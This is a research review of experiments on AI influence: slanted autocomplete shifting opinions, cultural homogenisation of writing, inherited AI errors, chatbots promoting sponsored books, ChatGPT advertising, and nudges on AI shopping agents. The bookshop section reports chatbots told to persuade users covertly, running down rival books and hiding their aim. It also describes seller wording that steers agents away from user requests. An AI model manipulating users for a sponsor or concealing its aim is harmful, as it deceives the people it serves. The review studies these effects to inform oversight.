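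The second experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 suggested text with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the AI suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who saw slanted suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while those who wrote unaided did not shift.

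### Why warnings did not help

Most participants did not notice the slant. About three-quarters of those who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the earlier social media experiment, 30% of the people whose views the assistant contradicted noticed an imbalance, compared with 10% of those whose views it supported.

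In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and informed others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the Cornell information scientist who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift:

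- People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance.
- They may infer what they think from what they have just written, as self-perception theory holds.
- The suggested arguments may come to mind more easily when people are next asked for their view, an effect called biased scanning.

The experiments could not distinguish between these three explanations, but each suggests why a warning might fail. A warning gives people a reason to distrust the assistant, but they may be persuaded by their own essay or by the reasons that happen to come to mind. A debriefing comes after they have written the essay.

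*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated assistant shifted from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's, which also fits biased scanning. In the light-bulb experiment by Dinner and colleagues, the default lost most of its effect when people first listed reasons for choosing the other bulb. The equivalent for autocomplete would be to write down one's own reasons before turning on suggestions. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This is a sensible precaution, but the experiments did not test it.

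### Indian and American writers

Suggestions can also change how people write even when nobody has deliberately slanted them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, had autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model the topic but no instruction to prefer American content.

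The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. When Indian participants began to write about a public figure, the first name the model suggested was never the one they chose.

Agarwal and colleagues measured similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. A score of 1 means that the numbers in two lists are in the same proportions. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, as would be expected if everyone draws on the same source of phrases.

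That leaves open which group moved towards the other. The researchers therefore compared texts by Indians who had suggestions with texts by Americans who did not, and then did the reverse. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. This fits the model's bias towards American writing, but the difference between the two figures is small. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat almost 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations although only 118 people wrote them.

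In a second test, the researchers trained a program to tell from a single text whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for texts written with suggestions. For the emails requesting leave, which did not mention foods or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time in the group with suggestions, so the program could barely tell those emails apart. Better grammar does not seem to explain the drops, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian texts.

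The texts written with suggestions lost specific cultural details. An Indian participant writing unaided about Diwali, the festival of lights, mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. One with suggestions described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time of happiness and warmth. An unaided description of biryani mentioned the Malabar style of cooking and a dates chutney, while an assisted one praised "rich flavors and spices".

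There is much less evidence that the suggestions changed what people liked. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without. Of those with suggestions, 13.9% wrote about Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those without. Agarwal and colleagues say these samples are too small for firm conclusions.

With suggestions, Indians finished each text 35% faster and Americans 30% faster, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The paper describes the benefit as greater for Americans, but this is true only of the benefit per accepted suggestion. Indians accepted more suggestions, 25% per task compared with 19% for Americans, and had to change them more often.

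How similar people's writing becomes may depend on the model. *When Stereotypes GTG* summarises an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of essays depended on how varied the assistant's suggestions were. A company could therefore reduce the sameness while keeping the feature, for example by offering several different continuations.

### After the help stops

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after its advice stops. The task involved no writing. Participants pretended to be clinicians and sorted pictures of dark and light cells into "positive" and "negative" for an invented disease, depending on which colour was more common. People working alone almost never made mistakes. A fictitious AI displayed its answer above each picture. It was always wrong on pictures with 40% dark and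 60% light cells, and right on all the others.

In the second of their three experiments, 199 people sorted 60 pictures with or without the AI's advice, and then 25 more without it. In the third, half of the 197 participants had the AI's advice first and then worked alone, and the other half did the reverse. In 2026 the same researchers ran a similar experiment with 243 people, some of whom first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). The table gives the share of wrong answers on the pictures where the AI was wrong.

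| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | AI advice, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | AI advice, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then AI advice | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, third experiment | Warning and AI advice, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| | AI advice without a warning, then alone | 35% | 24% |
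| | Warning, alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

People who had followed the AI's advice kept making its mistakes after the advice stopped. They also tended to repeat its error on new pictures that had no correct answer because they contained equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third experiment of the 2023 study, 80.7% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing them was not enough to prevent the effect.

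Vicente and Matute write that the influence lasts "in the long term", but the second phase immediately followed the first. They offer two explanations. Participants may have learned a new rule from the AI, which could last. Or they may have stopped looking closely at the pictures and needed time to start again, in which case the errors should fade with practice.

Practising alone first did not protect people either, though the researchers had expected it to. Participants who had sorted 40 pictures almost without error began to make the AI's mistakes once its advice appeared. This casts some doubt on Naaman's habit of writing down his own thoughts first, although sorting pictures is very different from forming an opinion.

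Warnings had mixed results. In the first experiment of 2026, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than students who were told nothing, mainly late in the assisted phase. Telling students that 80% of the recommendations were correct had no clear effect, although it means the same. A general warning reduced errors in the second experiment, with 198 people, but not significantly during the assisted phase of the third. After the advice stopped in the third experiment, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had worked alone, and the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the support for a general warning is weaker than they suggest.

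Warnings may still work better here than with autocomplete because participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. Someone writing about the death penalty has no similar way to check a suggested argument. A warning may lead them to look for false statements, but the suggestions could all be accurate and still be slanted by what they leave out.

People can also absorb an AI's bias while working with it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. Because the human answers were inconsistent, favouring the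 more common answer helped the program predict them.

New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. The main measure was their initial answer. Before they saw any of the program's answers, participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the program, the share of initial answers that were "more sad" was 50.7% in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. In a parallel version where the answers came from other people instead of the program, the bias did not grow.

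By the end, participants' judgments had moved about three-quarters of the way to the program's. If each answer they saw closed a fixed share of the remaining gap, that share would be roughly 0.5%. This is one of the few measured figures for the gradual drift that theorists describe, but it comes from half-second impressions of faces. People have no settled views about these, so their opinions on the death penalty are probably harder to change.

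Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but in this experiment the loop ran only once because they did not retrain the program on the answers of the people it had influenced. They also found that learning from an accurate AI improved people's judgments.

### What the experiments imply for commercial products

The experiments on opinions used a much stronger slant than a company is likely to build in by accident. In the social media study, 86% of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what such a system could do. When the model had only one hidden instruction and participants argued firmly for the other side, its suggestions began to favour their view. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction before the participant's latest sentence to keep the suggestions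 on the intended side.

An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and may mostly continue in the direction the writer has taken. That could make people surer of what they already think, but it would not push everyone towards the same view. The model's biases should matter most at the start of a text, when there is little writing for it to follow. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, GPT-4o offered Western suggestions by default and adapted once the text contained Indian details.

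A weak slant would also be hard to detect. Suppose a commercial assistant favoured one side of an issue in 55% of its sentences and the other in 45%, and that its effect on opinions shrank in proportion. The shift of about 0.2 standard deviations in the social media study would fall to about 0.025. Researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The effect may not shrink in proportion, but a study of ordinary size could miss a small effect that a product had on very many people.

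Naaman worries about this kind of effect. He told Science News that to change the result of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The changes in survey answers would have to last until election day and be large enough to change votes, and the experiments measured neither.

Commercial suggestions can be slanted even when nobody intended it. For an experiment on how people respond to biased statements, *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) took 20 gender-biased examples from Google's autocomplete, including the Spanish for "Men suppress their feelings". Because the researchers were looking for bias, the examples show that such suggestions occur but not how often. For systems that nobody deliberately slanted, there is better evidence of effects on style than on opinions. GPT-4o made Indian and American texts more alike without being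 instructed to, and Google's smart replies sped up conversations and improved how partners saw each other.

The experiments also differ from everyday use. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, and Agarwal and colleagues paid $2 for four texts and a survey. Both required a minimum length, which makes ready-made words more attractive. People writing to a friend or an employer have more reason to care about the wording, but they may also be in more of a hurry, and the fastest writers in the social media study were the most affected. The effect on ordinary users could therefore be larger or smaller than in the experiments.

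It is also unclear whether people who use suggestions for months would come to rely on them even more or learn to ignore them. Within single sessions, reliance tended to grow. Agarwal and colleagues' participants accepted 9.2% of suggestions in the first third of a text and 15.9% in the last, perhaps because the suggestions improved as the model had more text to work with. The people sorting cells also followed the AI's mistakes more often as the assisted phase went on.

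Williams-Ceci's experiments measured only short-term effects on attitudes. In the second, the researchers surveyed participants weeks before the writing task. Surveying them again a few weeks after the task would show how much of the shift remained.

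## Experiments with chatbots that recommend products

Unlike people using autocomplete, who are trying to write their own text, people who ask a chatbot what to buy are asking for advice. If the company behind the chatbot also sells advertising, it has a reason to influence that advice. Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured opinions with questionnaires. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead measured which products people chose in a realistic online shop.

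### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks. Each could choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, to receive after the study. Of the books each person saw, the software randomly marked a fifth as sponsored. Sponsored books therefore suited people as well as the others did, on average, and people would have chosen one about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect.

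The experiment compared five ways of promoting the sponsored books:

- **Search placement:** An ordinary search page listed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top and no label.
- **Chat placement:** A chatbot presented five books for each search in a row that users could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, but the chatbot described all five neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** The display was the same, but the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade users to choose the sponsored book.
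- **Labelled persuasion:** The chatbot had the same aim, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade users without letting them notice.

The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot user to one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They found no significant differences between the models.

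| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

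The difference between the two placement groups, 4.4 percentage points, was not statistically significant. There is therefore little sign that chatting leads people to choose sponsored products more often than searching does when the chatbot makes no attempt to sell them.

The persuasion group chose sponsored books 34.4 percentage points more often than the chat placement group, and the two groups differed only in the chatbot's instructions. If the sales talk drove nobody away from sponsored books, it persuaded nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

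This effect is much larger than those in the experiments on opinionated autocomplete. If people's leanings follow a bell curve, the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with a shift in opinions of about 0.2 in the social media study by Jakesch and colleagues. But their participants probably already had views on social media, whereas few people have a settled preference among five books a chatbot has just found for them.

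### What the label changed

Labelled persuasion lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points compared with unlabelled persuasion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Their published standard errors are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. Labels may therefore still reduce the chatbot's influence, but a label and a warning together fell far short of removing it, because people in the labelled group still chose sponsored books about twice as often as people in the chat placement group.

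The timing makes this comparison less certain. The search, chat placement and persuasion groups took part between 19 and 26 January 2026, and the labelled and concealed groups between 9 and 11 February. The later participants may have differed from the earlier ones or followed different news. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the chatbot's first advertisements, came out on 9 February. The comparison between labelled and concealed persuasion doesn't have this problem, since both groups took part at the same time. People chose sponsored books 14.8 points less often when the chatbot concealed its aim than when the study disclosed it.

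The transcripts suggest that a chatbot has to hold back to avoid detection, which may explain why hidden persuasion did not work better. Three language models classified the sales tactics in each description, and the researchers counted a tactic only when all three agreed. In the ordinary persuasion group, the chatbot used emotional or exaggerated praise almost every time it described a sponsored book, and rarely for other books. It was also 65 percentage points more likely to link sponsored books than other books to the user's own tastes. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an invented award, were rare.

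The chatbot also made unsponsored books sound less appealing. It was 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to describe one flatly, giving the user no reason to want it. These two tactics most strongly predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book. Matching a book to the user's tastes was the third strongest predictor, and the only form of promotion that significantly predicted the choice. Praise did not, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received it. These links are correlations, because each model chose its tactics to suit the conversation, and some conversations may have been easier to steer anyway.

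When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its aim, it described the unsponsored books more fairly. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the extra length of descriptions of sponsored books fell from 67 words to 29. Differences in tactics statistically accounted for 57% of the gap between concealed and ordinary persuasion.

The tactics may also explain why the label had so little effect. A "Sponsored" label marks one book as sponsored but doesn't show that the chatbot has played down the other four. The chatbot behaved almost the same with the label as without it, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Unlike participants in Vicente and Matute's cell-sorting experiments, these participants also had no good way to check the chatbot's claims, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. Shoppers on a real website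 can read reviews, so they may be harder to steer.

### Whether people noticed, and whether they minded

After the task, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection accuracy in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, averaged over all participants, with a score of zero for those who had noticed nothing. The averages are low mainly because of these zeros. Only 22.3% of the persuasion group and 14.6% of the concealed group reported any bias, but 80.1% and 68.0% of the books those participants named were sponsored.

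The 35.1% in the labelled group is harder to explain, because the labels identified the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have considered openly labelled promotion fair rather than biased.

To find out how much people valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots "generated genuine conviction", reasoning that people would readily have given up books they did not want.

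The test supports a weaker conclusion. In every group, most people preferred one dollar to their book, though the books cost more than seven dollars on average. In a pilot study that offered two dollars, nearly everyone took the money. Most participants therefore cared little about their book, whether or not a chatbot had promoted it, and people are probably easier to influence when they care little about the outcome. The offer also came right after the sales talk, before anyone had read a page. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search page users, but no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

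Steering may also have done participants little harm, because the sponsored book was always one of the five closest matches to their request. A company promoting a poor product could do more harm. Salvi and colleagues also expect that real advertisers could persuade even more people by matching products to each user.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer of a dollar. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The drop was just as large in the labelled group, although its members had known about the promotion from the start. The explanation described the study as an investigation of manipulation by AI, and people may have reacted to that description as well as to the facts. The 3.2-point drop in the chat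 placement group also suggests this, since that chatbot had not tried to persuade anyone.

This debriefing changed some decisions, unlike the one about slanted autocomplete. A dollar offer gives people an easy way to act on what they have learned, while changing an opinion may be harder.

Because each person shopped only once, the experiment can't show whether people would learn to distrust a chatbot that kept promoting products, or come to rely on it more.

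### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, limiting them to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. By October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the programme had tens of thousands of advertisers and was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

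OpenAI's main promise is that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also promises to label them, to keep them visually separate from the answer and to give advertisers only overall figures, such as the number of clicks. Under the rules it published in February, advertisements do not appear near conversations about health or politics, or in the accounts of people OpenAI believes are under 18.

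Users can easily dismiss a single advertisement, but to refuse all of them they have to either pay for a more expensive subscription or stay on the free plan and accept fewer messages a day.

EconoTimes describes how the system chooses an advertisement:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and looks for advertisements that match.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
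3. Filters check whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user.
4. An auction decides which advertisement appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. ChatGPT displays it below the answer, with a neutral introduction by a different model.

Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers cannot see the queries that OpenAI's system writes, and that OpenAI has no plans to report which prompts led to an advertisement. This helps keep conversations private, but it also means that even advertisers cannot check how well their advertisements fit what users asked.

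Of the five conditions in the bookshop experiment, chat placement is the closest to ChatGPT's advertising. It favoured the sponsor more, because the sponsored book came first among the recommendations and had no label, whereas ChatGPT puts a labelled advertisement after the answer. But OpenAI selects advertisements that fit the conversation, while the experiment picked its sponsored books at random. The 26.8% is therefore not a forecast of how many people will buy what ChatGPT advertises. The more useful finding is that changing the chatbot's hidden instructions had a much larger effect than changing where the product appeared.

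OpenAI's promise about answers therefore matters more than its promise about labels. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI uses separate models and code for advertising and for answers. Salvi and colleagues recommend this kind of separation, and suggest that regulators could require it and have independent auditors check the hidden instructions. Outsiders without access to those instructions would struggle to tell whether a recommendation had a commercial aim.

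In March 2026, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed advertisements. Neither finding is strong evidence about steering. Most participants in the bookshop experiment did not notice when a chatbot steered them, so their trust would probably have held up too. And users who are not interested in an advertisement below an answer can stop reading without dismissing it.

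Some of the formats have already changed. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported that, at launch, ChatGPT did not show advertisements after generating an image. In October, OpenAI introduced picture advertisements that appear while users wait for an image, as described in its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The label changed in June from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved from the top left of the box to the right-hand side, according to SEO-Day's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026). OpenAI can now also rewrite advertisers' headlines to make them more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). This doesn't alter ChatGPT's answer, but it means OpenAI's software helps write the sales message.

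### Talking to the advertiser's agent

A format that OpenAI began testing in September 2026 is closer to labelled persuasion. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that represent a business and that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that users can explain what they are looking for, ask questions and follow a link to the company's website. The conversation has its own label and is separate from the user's original ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI is testing the format with selected advertisers in the United States.

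The 55.5% result for labelled persuasion could be too high or too low for a Sponsored Agent. In the bookshop, one chatbot recommended sponsored and unsponsored books side by side, so people could take it for a neutral adviser. A Sponsored Agent openly works for one business, and people may discount what it tells them, as they would with a salesperson. It may also have no rival products to describe, which would give it fewer chances to use the two tactics that best predicted people's choices. But users who explain what matters to them give the agent the information it needs to match its product to their tastes.

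Sales figures alone would not show how persuasive these agents are, because people who start a conversation with one are already interested in the product. To measure that, OpenAI would have to offer the agent to a random selection of the people who click and compare their purchases with those of the rest.

### Software that shops for the user

Some people now leave the choice to an AI agent, a program that can read a shop's website, click its buttons and complete a purchase. Because an agent doesn't get tired or bored, people might expect it to ignore a preselected product that doesn't suit its user.

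Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested how nudges affect AI agents in a simulated online grocery shop modelled on an earlier experiment with people. They ran 3,600 agents, based on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each agent chose one product from each of six categories. Some agents shopped without nudges, some were given a default, and others saw a social-influence nudge, which appeals to what other people choose. The researchers also varied whether the models reasoned step by step before acting.

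Both nudges changed what the agents chose. Step-by-step reasoning made them less likely to follow the default, mainly in the companies' larger models, but more likely to follow the social cue, mainly in the smaller ones. A user who turns on more reasoning to make an agent shop more carefully may therefore only change which sales techniques work on it, especially with a smaller model.

An agent could keep a default because it treats the default as a recommendation, or because it reproduces a pattern from the human writing it learned from. It is unlikely to keep one to avoid the effort of choosing something else. Halimeh and colleagues measured only behaviour and do not claim that the agents think as people do. Following a nudge is not always a mistake, since a product's popularity may be a sensible reason to pick it if the user has expressed no preference. The nudge becomes a problem when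 it leads the agent away from what the user asked for.

Delegating shopping to an agent can also make a default harder to refuse. A person who sees a preselected product can untick it. If an agent does the shopping, the person may see only the finished order. To find out whether the shop's layout had influenced the agent's choice, they would have to go back through the alternatives themselves, which is the work they wanted the agent to do.

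Sellers have a reason to adapt their pages to AI shopping agents. Frey and Ethayarajh use the term "mecha-nudge" for a change in presentation that influences AI agents without making the page noticeably worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a product description. A person who can see the reviews may ignore the phrase, but it could sway an agent. The definition covers unintentional changes, such as when a seller copies a successful competitor's wording. It excludes prompt injection, in which someone plants text that acts directly on the model and may remove options it would otherwise have had.

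To look for such changes, Frey and Ethayarajh analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini, standing in for ChatGPT, choose products. They then trained a smaller model to predict those choices, once with the text of the listing and once without it. The more the text improves the predictions, the more information it contains that a machine can use.

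They measure this information in bits. If the smaller model gives the actual decision a probability p without the listing's text and q with it, the text contributes log₂(q/p) bits. For example, text that raises the probability from 50% to 80% contributes about 0.68 bits.

After ChatGPT's release, the average rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. In the same example, this increase would take the probability from 50% to about 55%. The increase faded over the following year and returned in late 2024, around the time ChatGPT became able to search live listings. A study with human readers found little or no change in how useful the listings were to people.

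Frey and Ethayarajh found no similar rise in text whose wording is regulated, and they report that sellers' use of AI writing tools cannot explain the trend. But they measured how predictable an agent's decision had become, not whether the agent now favoured the product, and clearer text can also make a rejection easier to predict. Listings with more machine-usable information had more reviews, a rough sign of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release. The researchers did not change any listings, so the link may exist because successful sellers adopted the new style sooner.

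## Experiments on defaults and on making refusal harder

Halimeh and colleagues found that defaults sway AI shopping agents, but researchers have tested defaults far more often on people. In the 58 datasets that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled, preselecting an option increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a statistically significant increase, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed a decrease. Defaults tended to work better for consumer decisions and worse for environmental ones.

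The 27 points are the gap between an opt-out default and an opt-in default. The gap between a default and no default can be much smaller if most people would have picked the default option anyway. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of people agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Compared with no default, making donation the default raised agreement by only 3 points, while the opposite default lowered it by 37.

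### What publication bias does to the average

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled about 450 results from more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges, with over two million participants in total. Defaults had the largest average effect of the nine techniques they compared, at 0.62 standard deviations. The average for all nudges was 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43.

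Averages like these can mislead, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. Suppose 1,000 teams test a nudge that does nothing, each comparing 50 people who get it with 50 who don't. About 25 teams will find a statistically significant benefit by chance, averaging 0.47 standard deviations. If only those 25 publish, anyone who pools the published studies will conclude that the nudge works well. With 5,000 people in each group, the significant results would average only 0.05. So one sign of publication bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, although small studies sometimes also test stronger interventions.

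Mertens and colleagues found this pattern in their data. They calculated that the true average might be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but they based their conclusions on the uncorrected figure. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines several statistical models of how results go missing and gives the most weight to those that best predict the published results.

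| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | Corrected average using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information, such as comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

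The paper's results are less negative than its title. For all nudges together, the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the data favoured an effect by about three to one, which is weak evidence. The evidence against an effect is stronger for information and assistance nudges.

A comparison with government trials also suggests that academic estimates of the effects of nudges are too high. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected every trial from two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for public bodies, so selective publication could not distort the average. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos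 attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which inflated the academic average more because the studies were small. Most of the government trials tested letters, emails and similar messages, so they provide little evidence about defaults.

Some critics object to the averages. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) argues that the figure of 8.7 points mixes results that are not comparable and includes some studies that do not properly test a nudge. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected averages can be near zero even if many nudges have real effects. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the results in the data from Mertens and colleagues are positive, an average near zero would then imply that a great many nudges backfired and went unpublished. But the published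 results would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot.

Replication Index then estimates an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations for the positive results alone. This is weaker evidence for nudges than it sounds, because positive results always have a positive average, even when as many nudges backfire as succeed. The spread of effects matters more for judging a particular design, because it is so wide that knowing an interface uses "a nudge" gives almost no indication of how much it changes behaviour.

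### Whether defaults are an exception

Defaults probably still have a larger effect than most other nudges after correcting for publication bias, but the evidence is indirect. Maier and colleagues give no separate figure for defaults. Their reanalysis includes them in a "structure" group with other techniques, such as changing the effort or the range of options involved. This group has the largest corrected average, at 0.12 standard deviations. For a choice that would otherwise split people evenly, that is about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from no effect to about 21 points.

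Defaults can be roughly compared with nudges in general using "trim and fill", a correction method that looks for gaps in the pattern of published results and adds estimates for the studies that seem to be missing. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied it to the data on all nudges, and the average effect fell to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to defaults, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80, because the missing studies seemed to have large effects. Szaszi and colleagues are less sceptical about defaults than about other nudges, but they rely on the Jachimowicz analysis for this exception. The literature search for that analysis ended in May 2017, and Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that tests for publication bias can go wrong when results vary as much as theirs do.

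More recent syntheses cover even more studies but do not settle the matter. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and "boosts", which teach people to make better decisions. The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 after it, according to the abstract in New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025). *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses on nudges, in which the corrected average was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers who carried out that synthesis rated most of the meta-analyses as poor and could not reliably identify when nudges work. For climate-related behaviour, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) also found an average near zero after correction, though nudges kept a small effect.

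Large experiments that test one design at a time are more useful than pooling more studies of different nudges, which is unlikely to show what a preselected box does in an app. Several such experiments have examined what happens when refusing takes more work. The pooled evidence on that question is thin. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) puts the average effect of making an option less convenient at 0.67 standard deviations, slightly above its figure of 0.58 for defaults. But the estimate for inconvenience rests on five results, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.14 and 1.19.

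### Refusing an identity-protection plan

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, ran two experiments on representative samples of American consumers. In the first, participants filled in a survey about privacy and then read that the researchers had enrolled them in a plan to protect them against identity theft. It would be free at first and would later cost a monthly fee. The plan did not exist, and nobody paid anything, but participants learned this only at the end. Everyone could refuse, but the steps differed between three groups:

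- **Control:** People chose between accepting and declining on a single screen.
- **Mild dark patterns:** The first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", with no button for declining. People who chose the second then had to state that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason.
- **Aggressive dark patterns:** After the same opening, people who tried to refuse had to go through up to three pages about identity theft, waiting at least ten seconds on each. A confusingly worded question then asked whether they were sure they wanted to decline.

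In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) gives two versions of the results. The second counts everyone who dropped out of the experiment as having refused.

| Group | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

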